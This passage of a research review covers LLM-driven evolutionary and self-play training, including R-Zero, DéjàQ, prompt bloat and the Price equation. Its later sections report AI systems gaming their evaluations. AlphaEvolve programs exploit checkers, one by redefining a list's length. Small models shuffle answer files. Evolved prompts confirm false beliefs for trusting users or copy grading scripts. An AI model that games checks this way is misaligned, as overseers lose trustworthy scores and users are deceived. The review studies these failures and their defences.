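Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero for four rounds on models of three sizes. The table gives average scores on the mathematics benchmarks, which are outside the loop and don't change.

| Model size (weights) | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
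| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

When Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for five rounds, most of the gain came in the first, and every model later lost some of it. Larger models kept improving for longer. The 4-billion-parameter model fell to 42.9, almost exactly where it had started.

The questions seemed to be getting harder. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and used GPT-4o's answers as the correct ones. The solver from the first round got 59% of the first round's questions right, but only 47% of the third round's. Badly worded questions or mistakes by GPT-4o may explain some of this drop, since either would also lower the solver's score.

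However, these questions had already passed R-Zero's difficulty filter. In their own runs, Dineen and colleagues tracked difficulty before filtering and found that the typical question became too easy. Between the first and second rounds, the average share of the solver's answers that agreed rose from 50% to 86% with the 4-billion-parameter models, and from 71% to 92% with the 8-billion-parameter ones. In their version, the challenger also gets no reward for questions above the filter's limit of 70% agreement.

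This is close to disengagement. The reward still favoured questions of moderate difficulty, but the challenger was writing few of them. If every question in a group earns no reward, the challenger's training has no basis for favouring one over another. Rewarding moderate difficulty prevents the challenger from winning with impossibly hard questions, but it doesn't guarantee that the challenger will keep finding suitable ones.

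### Old questions in new words

R-Zero's challenger also returned to questions from earlier rounds. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar earlier ones, and the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Over the same period, R-Zero's penalty for repetition within a batch fell, so by that measure the questions were becoming more varied.

GPT-4o had instructions to count two questions as duplicates if they used the same mathematical technique, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt, so the percentages are probably higher than most people would give. A close match also becomes easier to find as the stock of old questions grows, which could explain some of the rise.

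Li and colleagues show duplicates that are easy to recognise. Three questions ask, in slightly different words, how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels together. Another pair is harder to spot. In one question, people paint ten houses in a row using three colours, and in the other, a mayor assigns ten colours to twenty houses, with neighbouring houses required to differ in both. Each is solved by counting the choices for the first house, then multiplying by one less than that number for each later house.

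Huang and colleagues' figures suggest why old questions kept returning. The third-round solver got 61% of the first round's questions right, only two points more than the first-round solver. Old kinds of question were apparently still hard enough to earn a good reward, so the reward did not push the challenger to abandon them. This differs from the cycle of A, B and C, in which an old strategy succeeds again because the population has lost its defence. R-Zero's solver had not become worse at the old questions, but two more rounds of training had barely improved it.

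### A memory of past questions

R-Diverse, Li and colleagues' modified version of R-Zero, keeps a memory of the usable questions from every earlier round. It penalizes a new question for being too similar to its closest match in the memory or to the memory as a whole:

penalty = ½ × (closest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × (average similarity − 0.25)

Two questions that the program measures as identical have a similarity of 1. If either bracket is negative, it counts as zero. A question with a closest similarity of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.35 gets a penalty of 0.25, which is half the maximum difficulty reward of 0.5. The average matters because a question could differ from each earlier question and still belong to a crowded topic.

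To compare the skills that questions require, a second model translates each question into a short Python program that solves it. The program uses neutral variable names and keeps the question's numbers separate from the method. Suppose a farm has chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs between them. The program contains two equations, x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94. A question about motorcycles and cars with 35 vehicles and 94 wheels gives the same equations. An embedding model then compares the programs instead of the questions. The translation doesn't have to be perfect, as long as similar questions produce similar programs.

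R-Diverse also uses the memory to prevent forgetting by drawing 30% of the solver's training questions from earlier rounds. The table compares average mathematics scores.

| Model size (weights) | Untrained | R-Zero, round 3 | R-Zero, round 5 | R-Diverse, round 3 | R-Diverse, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| 8 billion | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

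R-Diverse's average rose in every round at both sizes. The share of its questions that GPT-4o counted as duplicates fell from 59% to 53%, even though its memory of old questions was also growing, so a larger memory can't be the only reason duplicates rose in R-Zero.

The average rose steadily, but some scores swung widely. The smaller model scored 11.7, 2.2, 6.3, 16.0 and 11.0 on AIME-2025 over the five rounds. About two-thirds of its total gain came in the first round, when there were no earlier rounds to draw on. The later gains are modest, and the clearer benefit is that R-Diverse avoided R-Zero's decline.

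R-Diverse's memory and its skill-based comparison both seem to have helped. On the smaller model, the method scored 49.6 without the memory and 50.5 without the comparison. Removing only the old questions from the solver's training lowered the score to 51.2, which is consistent with some forgetting.

Li and colleagues also tested solvers from each round on questions from every round, as researchers do with older co-evolutionary systems. Each solver correctly answered between 47% and 51% of the questions written for it, so the score within the loop hardly moved, even though the solver and the questions had both changed a great deal. The final solver correctly answered 60.5% of the first round's questions, compared with 47.5% for the untrained model. The first round's solver correctly answered only 41% of the last round's questions.

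### Wrong answers as training targets

R-Diverse and R-Zero both treat the solver's most common answer as correct. Huang and colleagues checked these answers against those of two stronger models. The table gives the percentage that matched for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Round | Checked by GPT-4o | Checked by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 71 |
| 2 | 69 | 56 |
| 3 | 63 | 49 |
| 4 | – | 42 |

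The two checks used different samples and gave different levels, but both showed a steep fall. By the fourth round, according to Gemini, most of the answers that earned the solver a reward were wrong.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong answers are the main cause of R-Zero's decline. The answers' accuracy fell at nearly the same rate for all three model sizes, from about 70% to between 42% and 45%, but the smallest model peaked after one round and the largest after three. The researchers suggest that models may also deteriorate from training only on their own output, which can reduce variety and amplify biases.

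This argument rules out a single accuracy level below which every model gets worse. Wrong answers could still be the cause, because fewer of them may be enough to harm small models. R-Diverse is better evidence for Huang and colleagues' view. It also trains on majority answers, yet it kept improving for five rounds, although its more varied questions may also have had more accurate answers.

Dineen and colleagues changed R-Zero so that the challenger supplies the correct answer along with the question. Accuracy fell in their runs too, from 56–81% in the first round to 32–39% in the last. In the last round of their ordinary 8-billion-parameter run, 510 questions passed the difficulty filter. GPT-4.1 mini judged 465 of them well posed but agreed with the challenger's answer to only 163. Most of the faulty training examples were therefore well-posed questions with wrong answers.

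### When the faulty problems look best

A language model can make a problem look hard by wording it badly or storing the wrong answer. Hillis's test lists could not have this fault, because any list of sixteen numbers has a correct order and a program can check whether a network has produced it. Dineen and colleagues make the same point about games such as Go, where the rules ensure that a hard position really is hard.

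DéjàQ relies on learnability to remove such problems. To test whether this works, Röpke and colleagues froze the model, evolved the archive for 100 rounds of mutation and had GPT-5 mini check the resulting problems. They did this with the original model and again with models that had finished training. The table gives the percentage of invalid problems.

| Version of DéjàQ | Before training | After training |
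|---|---|---|
| Setting rewrites only | 22.2 | 35.7 |
| All three rewrites | 43.7 | 36.6 |

Before training, the version with all three rewrites made about twice as many invalid problems as the version that changes only the setting, as one would expect when the model has to work out new answers. After training, the version with all three rewrites made slightly fewer invalid problems. The setting-only version made more, although it is supposed to keep the mathematics and the answer the same.

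More seriously, the relationship between learnability and validity reversed. With the original model, problems with higher learnability were less likely to be invalid, so selection helped remove errors, but with the trained models they were more likely to be invalid.

This can happen even if the number of invalid problems doesn't increase. Suppose the model writes 100 problems, 64 valid and 36 invalid, and the archive keeps those above some level of learnability. The shares that pass are invented for this example.

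| | Valid problems kept | Invalid problems kept | Invalid share of the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: half the valid and a fifth of the invalid pass | 32 | 7.2 | 18% |
| After training: a tenth of the valid and a fifth of the invalid pass | 6.4 | 7.2 | 53% |

The invalid problems are the same in both rows. The valid ones have stopped passing because the model now solves them nearly every time. A problem the model solves 95% of the time has a learnability of about 0.05. But if a problem has two reasonable readings and the model picks each one half the time, its learnability stays at the maximum of 0.25, however good the model becomes at mathematics.

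Röpke and colleagues conjecture a similar explanation. As the model improves, it becomes harder to write problems that are new, correct and still challenging, so invalid problems make up a larger share of what remains. They think DéjàQ makes this worse because it rewards the model only for solving problems. The same model also writes the problems, but its training doesn't directly improve how well it writes them.

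A second experiment tested whether errors build up with repeated rewriting alone. Röpke and colleagues rewrote 200 starting problems ten times each, without selection. The share of invalid problems did not rise significantly with the number of rewrites, and the trained models made fewer invalid problems than the original model. The setting-only version had shown the opposite in the evolving archive. Selection is a likely reason, because a faulty problem with a high score can become a parent, and rewriting its setting keeps its wrong answer. The comparison isn't exact, because some chains of rewrites ended early when the model's output was unusable.

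### Which remedies address which failure?

R-Diverse is good evidence that a memory of past questions reduces repetition, but the memory doesn't check the answers. R-Diverse stores each question with the majority answer from the round that produced it, so a wrong answer can return to training later. Reusing old questions may still be better than using only new ones if the answers from early rounds are more accurate, as they were in R-Zero.

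New human-labelled problems provide answers that don't depend on the solver. Huang and colleagues trained models on a set of human-labelled mathematics problems, either directly or after one or more rounds of R-Zero. Starting with R-Zero raised the final score by up to 2.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 3.7 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's final score was 51.3 with two rounds of R-Zero but 49.6 with three. Its score from R-Zero alone had risen slightly in the third round, so the model may have become a worse starting point before its benchmark scores showed any harm.

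Mixing the human problems into R-Zero's training also worked better than using either kind of problem alone, but not as well as training on the human problems afterwards. R-Few, which Dineen and colleagues mention as related work, adds a little human supervision to keep the loop stable.

The clean starting problems that DéjàQ periodically returns to its archive are likely to score badly once the model has improved. After training, the model solved about 94% of test problems of the same kind, and a problem with that success rate has a learnability below 0.06. An ambiguous problem can easily score higher and replace it.

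Röpke and colleagues propose training the problem writer alongside the solver. R-Zero does this, and its answers still became less accurate. Its problem writer, called the challenger, earns a reward when the solver's answers to a question differ from one another, whether the question is hard or faulty. Training for this reward didn't make the challenger better at mathematics either. In Dineen and colleagues' experiment, the 8-billion-parameter challenger averaged 38.9 on the mathematics tests before training and 38.8 after.

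A larger challenger did not solve the problem. When Dineen and colleagues paired a 4-billion-parameter solver with an 8-billion-parameter challenger, the solver averaged 38.8, compared with 38.3 when both models had 4 billion parameters. Using one model for both jobs was worse than using two. Huang and colleagues found that only 33% of the shared model's answers were correct by the third round, compared with 49% for separate models, and the shared model's benchmark score declined after the first round.

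Deng and colleagues got results close to R-Zero's without training the writer, and the solver improved further when they replaced the writer with a model available only through a company's servers. So a better writer can sometimes help, but for keeping out faulty problems, what the writer's reward measures probably matters more than whether the writer is trained. Rewarding validity as well as difficulty would require a signal other than the solver's disagreement to tell difficult problems from faulty ones.

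An outside model can provide that check, as GPT-5 mini did when Dineen and colleagues tested their questions outside the loop. Only 20% to 31% of the questions in each set passed, but those from ordinary R-Zero still raised the fresh model's average by about eight points. However, this check makes R-Zero depend on a stronger model. It also works only while the checking model can solve the problems reliably, so a solver that caught up with its checker would face the same difficulty again.

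## What changes in a population that nobody selected for?

Faulty problems spread through DéjàQ's archive because they scored well. But a population can also change in ways that don't improve its scores. Its prompts may grow longer because length happens to correlate with high scores, or because each rewrite is a little longer than its parent. In the second case, the prompts would grow even if the program chose survivors at random.

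### Two reasons for an average to change

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 and the DarwinTunes researchers used, separates these two causes. Take any trait that has a number, such as a prompt's length. Let z be a parent's value for the trait, w the number of offspring it leaves divided by the average number, and Δz the difference between its offspring's value and its own. Then

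change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The first part, the selection term, is a covariance. It is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if there is no relationship. The second part, the transmission term, is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, with more weight on parents that have more offspring.

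Suppose a population has four prompts of 20, 40, 60 and 80 words, so the average is 50, and every rewrite adds ten words. The table shows what happens under three patterns of survival.

| Offspring left by the four prompts, shortest first | Selection term | Transmission term | New average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | +10 | 60 |
| 0, 0, 2, 2 | +20 | +10 | 80 |
| 1, 2, 0, 1 | −5 | +10 | 55 |

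The first row has no selection because every prompt leaves one offspring. Average prompt length still grows by ten words a generation and would reach 350 words after thirty generations. In the last row, selection favours shorter prompts, but the average rises anyway because rewriting adds more words than selection removes.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, ran three simulations with 1,000 singers, each of whom learned from five singers in the previous generation. In the first, singers with predictable songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but simplified what they heard. In the third, elaborate singers attracted more learners, but the learners simplified the songs so much that the music became more predictable anyway. The graphs of the average song over 20 generations from the three simulations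 look almost identical.

The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict the next generation, but it can show where a change came from. Nettle explains that in genetics the transmission term is usually close to zero, because copying DNA doesn't push a trait in any particular direction. Biologists can therefore often take a steady trend as a sign of selection. That inference is much less safe when a person or a language model makes the copies.

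### Which way does a language model rewrite?

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts along chains of language models for 50 rewrites. Each text had exactly one successor, so there was no selection. The texts drifted towards typical levels of toxicity, positivity and difficulty, and more weakly towards a typical length. The drift was stronger with open-ended instructions than with more restrictive ones.

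To measure the pull, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its starting value. Suppose the final length in characters is 900 plus a tenth of the starting length. A text of 500 characters would grow to 950, one of 5,000 would shrink to 1,400, and only one of 1,000 would stay the same length. The transmission term can therefore be positive for short texts and negative for long ones, so a constant ten words per rewrite is a simplification.

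The same thing happens to computer programs. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models mutate small programs that steer an agent around a grid. They accepted every valid mutation, in chains of 300 mutations. They also recorded each program's skeleton, which keeps its structure of loops and conditions but leaves out details such as whether the agent turns left or right. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of mutations led back to a skeleton the chain had already visited. Many chains ended up alternating between a few forms. Changing the wording of the instruction or the model affected how fast the chains converged but didn't prevent it.

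A classical mutation operator, which replaces a random branch of the program with random code, did not converge as much. So when a language model writes the new candidates, a population may lose variety even if selection is weak. The chains may exaggerate the problem, because the model saw only the current program and used a very small programming language.

### Programs that grow without improving

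In the early 1990s, researchers in genetic programming noticed that their programs often began to grow rapidly partway through a run, usually without a matching rise in score. They called this bloat. Bloated programs take longer to run, are hard to read and may do worse on new cases.

Crossover can't produce this growth directly. When two programs swap branches, one gains exactly what the other loses, so their average size stays the same. In Price's equation, the transmission term for size is zero on average, so any lasting growth must come from selection. Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, reached the same conclusion by evolving programs that guide an artificial ant along a trail, with and without selection.

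This growth seems odd at first, because the score took no account of size. Langdon and Poli explain it by counting programs. After a while, improvements become rare, and most surviving offspring do exactly as well as their parents. There are many more long programs than short ones that do the same thing. Suppose a program can use x, 0, 1, addition, subtraction and multiplication. There is one way to write x with a single symbol, five ways with three symbols (x + 0, 0 + x, x − 0, x × 1 and 1 × x), and more than 25 with five symbols. A search that keeps finding new versions of the same solution will therefore mostly find longer ones.

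Two other explanations concern what crossover does to a program's useless code. This code may protect a program by making crossover less likely to break something that matters. It also tends to sit in small branches, and replacing one of these leaves the score unchanged but usually adds a bigger branch. A third explanation is that repeated crossover creates many programs too small to solve the problem. Selection removes them, so the surviving parents are larger than average. More than one of these effects could operate in the same run.

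The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for size, making a candidate's fitness its score minus c times its length. Choosing c is difficult because a penalty that is far too large produces tiny, useless programs, while one that is too small has little effect. In the summarization example at the start, "Summarise this article, naming everyone involved" scored 47 with six words, and "Summarise this article" scored 41 with three. If c is one point per word, the longer prompt still has the higher fitness, 41 to 38. If c is three points per word, the shorter prompt has the higher fitness, 32 to 29, although its summaries are worse.

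One way to set c is to recalculate it in each generation:

c = Cov(length, score) / Var(length)

The covariance between length and the penalised score is then Cov(length, score) − c × Var(length) = 0. If the number of offspring is proportional to the penalised score, selection no longer changes the average length. This works well with crossover, which doesn't change the average either. But the prompts in the first example would still grow by ten words a generation, because their growth comes from rewriting.

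### Do evolved prompts bloat?

Language models seem to lengthen the prompts they rewrite. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) write in *SPLICE* that, without a penalty, prompts keep growing because the rewriting model mostly adds text. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), GEPA's final prompts were about twice as long as the starting ones. Some of the additions were useful knowledge, such as a standard technique in algebra, so growth alone is not evidence of bloat.

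Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, compared GEPA with a method of their own on seven tasks. Both started from deliberately poor prompts.

| | Starting prompt | GEPA | ESPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 31.1 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| Average length (characters) | 214 | 1,878 | 1,004 |
| HotpotQA accuracy (%) | 25.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 |
| HotpotQA length (characters) | 89 | 2,845 | 1,008 |

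GEPA's prompts became much longer but also much more accurate, so most of the growth may have been worthwhile. The evidence for bloat is that a shorter prompt did at least as well. On HotpotQA, GEPA's prompt had nearly three times as many characters as the shorter one and about the same accuracy. Growth that continues after the score levels off is another sign of bloat. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) reports this for a different method on HotpotQA, where most of the gain came early but the prompt kept getting longer.

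Liu and colleagues blame GEPA's use of only a few errors at a time. They estimate that it needs about 15 rounds to have a 95% chance of sampling every kind of error, and meanwhile it adds a separate rule for each symptom. They also point out that a long prompt can win by luck when candidates are compared on only 30 examples. Their method gives the rewriting model all the errors at once. One of its four kinds of rewrite must merge rules without lengthening the prompt, and another softens or removes harmful rules. These changes act directly on the transmission term, and the method needs no length penalty.

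Acharya and colleagues penalise a prompt according to how much it has grown relative to the starting prompt. Suppose the penalty is two percentage points of accuracy for every added length equal to the original, so a prompt that has tripled in length loses four points. If the most accurate prompt is three times the original length, the search could prefer another one because of the penalty, but the prompt with the highest true penalised accuracy can be at most four points less accurate. This limit depends on the length of the starting prompt. If someone starts with ten words and the best prompt needs a hundred, the same penalty subtracts 18 points and could rule out a very useful prompt.

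### Were R-Zero's longer questions bloat?

Training problems can grow longer too. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, tracked the questions that R-Zero's challenger generated during training. The questions became less varied in the first 50 steps, as a measure based on distinct pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20. The measure then rose again, but the questions were also becoming much longer, and longer questions tend to contain more distinct pairs.

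The questions also seemed to get harder. Yu and colleagues tested the same untrained model on questions from different stages, with Gemini 2.5 Pro supplying the correct answers, and the model got more of the later questions wrong. They conclude that R-Zero's questions became harder mainly because they were longer, not because they needed deeper reasoning, and they call this reward hacking.

The growth in question length was an exploit if length raised the reward. It could have done so, because a long, confusing question could divide the solver's answers more evenly and share less wording with the others in its batch, both of which would raise its reward. If long questions received no more reward than short ones, the growth would look more like bloat, or like a drift in the challenger's writing unrelated to the reward.

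An exploit seems more likely, but the trends aren't enough to confirm it, since length and difficulty rose together and either could have driven the other. The most direct test is whether longer questions in the same batch earned higher rewards. Another is whether the solver's accuracy recovers when the late questions are shortened without changing the mathematics. Useful content can also make questions longer, as it apparently did when Dineen and colleagues blocked part of the challenger's vocabulary.

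Yu and colleagues' own system, R-Few, shows the challenger up to five human-written examples before it writes a question. Its questions stayed about the same length as they became harder, so a challenger can raise difficulty without writing longer questions. With human examples equal to 5% of a large public dataset, R-Few's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 on nine tests, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero. R-Few's solver also trained on the human examples, so the improvement can't be attributed to shorter questions alone.

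### A market for arithmetic

A simulated market shows more clearly how selection on one trait changes another. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. A typical question was (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions the model receives before each question.

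Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors cost nothing, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed it and picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random. A language model, instructed only to rewrite the prompt "with variation", then turned that survivor's prompt into a replacement agent's. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model received any information about the payments, and the agents had no feedback or memory.

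Both markets were harsh at the start. In the market that fined errors, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, but the first agents were right only 37% of the time. They lost an average of 215 units a round, enough to bankrupt a typical agent in about five rounds. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent could afford 100 tokens per answer, but the first agents used about 309.

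In a third condition, which had no payments or bankruptcies, the program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewrites of randomly chosen prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, and the table gives the averages.

| | Accuracy, first round (%) | Accuracy, last round (%) | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37 | 94 | 312 | 443 |
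| Tokens charged | 37 | 10 | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38 | 67 | 310 | 383 |

The evolved prompts are easy to interpret. They included advice such as "Double-check your calculations" where errors cost money, and lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" where tokens did. At the end, the average agent in the token market still used 160 tokens and lost 60 units a round, so there was still pressure to write less.

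### Traits that move together

Accuracy fell in the token market because it was tied to token use, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. A model that multiplies five-digit numbers step by step in writing uses more tokens and makes fewer mistakes, so selecting for short answers also selected for less accurate ones. Biologists call characteristics linked in this way correlated traits. Across all 1,751 agents, average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was about as strong within each condition, including the one without selection, so it came from how the model works rather than from the market.

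In the Price equation, the selection term for accuracy was negative because accurate agents wrote more, lost money and left fewer offspring. The designer of a real market like this would probably call the result an exploit, since the agents were paid for answers that were nearly always wrong, but no agent had to be cunning to produce it.

Training a single model can have the same effect. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation for reinforcement learning. The population is the set of possible responses, and a response's "offspring" is the factor by which training multiplies its probability. If the trait is a fixed property of the response, such as agreeing with the user, the transmission term is zero and only the covariance remains.

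In one experiment, a small model trained on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer from another person. Only correct answers earned a reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow them, and in a separate test it followed almost every wrong one. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, they had almost no effect by the end of training. The Price equation accounted for the change in the suggestions' influence to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the suggestion completely determined whether the model chose that answer.

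Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, but the example is not a pure case, because following the suggestion did help the model earn rewards. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is better than a guess. Their simpler simulation illustrates hitchhiking better. They gave each possible response a quality that affected its reward and a label that didn't. Training made the label more common when it tended to go with high quality and less common when it tended to go with low quality.

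The market also changed how many of the 20 founding agents had descendants at the end.

| | Founders with surviving descendants | Share of the final population from the leading founder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 5.1 | 47 |
| Tokens charged | 1.3 | 93 |
| No selection | 6.7 | 32 |

In eight of the ten runs with tokens charged, every final agent descended from one founder. Genetic drift alone could explain much of this loss, because about 13 of the 20 founding lineages disappeared when the program removed agents at random. The token market replaced about two agents a round, the same as random removal, so its additional losses are good evidence of selection. The market that fined errors replaced only 0.74 agents a round on average and still ended with fewer lineages than random removal.

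### From 38% to 67% with no selection

Accuracy rose by 29 points even in the condition without selection, where the program chose parents and removed agents at random. The rewriting model may have tended to add advice common in prompts, such as instructions to work carefully. Token use rose too, from 310 to 383, which fits this explanation.

Neither rise was statistically significant. The probability of a change in accuracy at least this large arising by chance was 0.039 for that test alone, but 0.117 after Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted for the 12 tests they ran. However, they acknowledge that ten runs are too few to rule out a substantial bias in the rewriting.

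Comparing the results with a control that had no selection changes the estimate of selection's effect. From the first round to the last, accuracy rose by 57 points in the market where errors were costly and fell by 27 in the market where tokens were costly. Compared with the control, last-round accuracy was 27 points higher in the first market and 57 points lower in the second. Selection may therefore have had a smaller effect than the change between rounds suggests in the first market, and a larger one in the second. The rise in token use where errors were costly can't confidently be attributed to selection, because the final figure of 443 was not significantly different from 383.

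These subtractions are rough. The condition without selection made nearly three times as many replacements as the market that fined errors, so any bias in the rewriting had more chances to build up. The bias may also depend on the prompt. A model might add careful advice to an ordinary prompt but leave "Silence is mandatory" alone. Applying the Price equation to each generation would be more exact, since each new agent's parent was known.

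### The dispute over DarwinTunes

On the website DarwinTunes, listeners' ratings decided which loops of music would breed. MacCallum and colleagues saw the experiment as evidence that consumers' choices shape how music evolves. In *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012) replied that its design gave selection too large a role, because the program altered the loops at random, whereas real musicians change what they hear in ways that suit their minds and habits.

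In some experiments, people learned an artificial language and passed it on to the next learner. Nobody selected among the languages, but they still acquired basic properties of real ones. Claidière and colleagues found this strikingly similar to the DarwinTunes result. Nettle gives an example from music. When people passed on rhythms without any selection, the rhythms also moved towards features common in human music. So a piece of music with those features could owe them to listeners' choices, musicians' changes, or both.

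This objection is to treating the DarwinTunes website as a model of musical history, where the people who pass on the music also reshape it. It doesn't undermine the experiment's result, because the experiment included a control population without human choice.

Prompt evolution is closer to the language experiments than to DarwinTunes, because a language model does not change prompts at random. In GEPA, the model also sees what went wrong. Prompts may therefore improve because the model writes good revisions, regardless of which ones the program keeps. To test this, researchers could run the same model twice with the same feedback and number of rewrites, selecting survivors by score in one run and at random in the other. They would then compare the two final populations on new tasks, using each population's average as well as its best prompt, because picking the best prompt is itself a form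 of selection.

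## Where does the comparison with older systems break down?

Unlike random mutation, a language model's rewrites can draw on a description of the task and on the many attempts at similar tasks in its training data. This makes the search faster, but it also allows the search to find exploits that random changes would almost never produce.

### Mutations that draw on knowledge

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, evolves computer programs by using language models to mutate them. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of samples from its language models, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions with smaller models and less context.

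Unlike random mutation, AlphaEvolve can also use a hint. One problem was to build the smallest possible set of points with a certain property, and AlphaEvolve's first sets were too large. The researchers then said in the instructions that a much smaller set was possible, without explaining how to build it, and AlphaEvolve eventually found sets of that size.

The system also found loopholes, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". Some arose because a checker tested a condition only at selected points. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the checker tests only whole numbers. The function (x − 1)(x − 2) passes because it is zero at 1 and 2 and positive at every other whole number, but it is −0.25 at 1.5.

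Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, gave AlphaEvolve to 11 mathematicians for three months and interviewed them about their work. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but one user found that an evolved program had defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant for it.

Suppose the evaluator counts the points in a list by checking the list's length. Python lets a programmer define a new type of list that returns any number as its length, so a program could raise its score by passing off a list of three points as a list of a thousand, without changing the evaluator's code. Random mutation would be very unlikely to assemble such a definition, because it takes several pieces of code that are useless separately. But definitions of this kind are common in ordinary software, and a language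 model can write one in a single step.

AlphaEvolve's developers had collected many common exploits and built a critique agent, a language model that checks each new experiment for these exploits before it starts. The agent caught common loopholes, but others still appeared often during the runs. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Users dealt with this by starting a short run, watching it, and restarting with a corrected evaluator. The study doesn't count exploits with and without the agent, so it can't show how many the agent prevented.

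Some exploits in these newer systems are as crude as those in older systems. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when there isn't room for all of it. In two of four early runs, the winning program had lost a few characters from the line that selects the most important items, a change that a random deletion could have produced. It therefore kept everything and scored 95.6, about the same as a model with no memory limit. With the line corrected, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 on a fuller test.

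A model's knowledge can also help keep exploits out. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent reads every program that passes the evaluator, and any program it judges to be an exploit can't become a parent. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) has an agent run GEPA from written instructions that include an order, in capitals, not to cheat. That order would be useless with a random mutation operator, and even with a model it covers only what the model recognises as cheating.

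This advantage may shrink if the rewriting model itself trains on the scores. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a model trained to write and improve machine-learning programs. In early experiments, small models learned to shuffle the sample answer file on difficult tasks and submit it as their predictions. The developers then had another model inspect each program before it ran, and gave any exploit a reward of −0.5. Without such a check, training makes exploits more common among new candidates before selection begins.

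### How much does reading a prompt reveal?

Krcah watched his best jumpers move and discovered that they were falling poles. He would have learned very little from the numbers inside an evolved neural network. A prompt is made of words, so a person may be able to find an exploit by reading it. The output of older systems was sometimes readable too. GenProg's patches were code, and Qi and colleagues examined them one by one.

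In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll tested how much it helps to read optimized prompts. They built three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards and compared GEPA's prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning. In one task, simulated users ask about a false belief, and each user's past conversations show whether they tend to trust AI advice. The reward favours confirming the belief for trusting users and correcting it for sceptical ones.

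GEPA's prompt for this task sorted users into "The Skeptic" and "The Believer" and gave opposite instructions for the two groups. The reinforcement-learning models very rarely mentioned the user's level of trust in their written reasoning. Across all three tasks, most of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploit, while the trained models' reasoning did so less consistently. Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks in which a model can exploit the reward without writing out its reasoning, so the comparison probably favours prompts.

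They also had a language model delete the exploitative instructions. The faulty reward generally fell and performance on the real goal rose. The exploit became less common but didn't always disappear, because some harmless-looking lines had the same effect. In a task with false hints, some of which looked like grading scripts, one prompt described the model as a "logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy the script's answer more often. In the task about false beliefs, advice to use words such as "Quantum" tended to make the model confirm the belief.

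Someone reading the evolved prompt can also miss an exploit that the model already uses. In an early version of the third task, the model was supposed to criticise its own work, and a grader read the criticism. The model often left the criticism out even with the original prompt, so the evolved prompt didn't need an instruction to omit it.

Over-fitting can be easier to spot in a prompt. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA evolved a prompt for an agent that does command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. It included lessons headed with the names of particular test tasks, and one lesson listed phrases that the checking program looked for in the output. Anyone who read these lessons would suspect that the prompt might do worse on other tasks.

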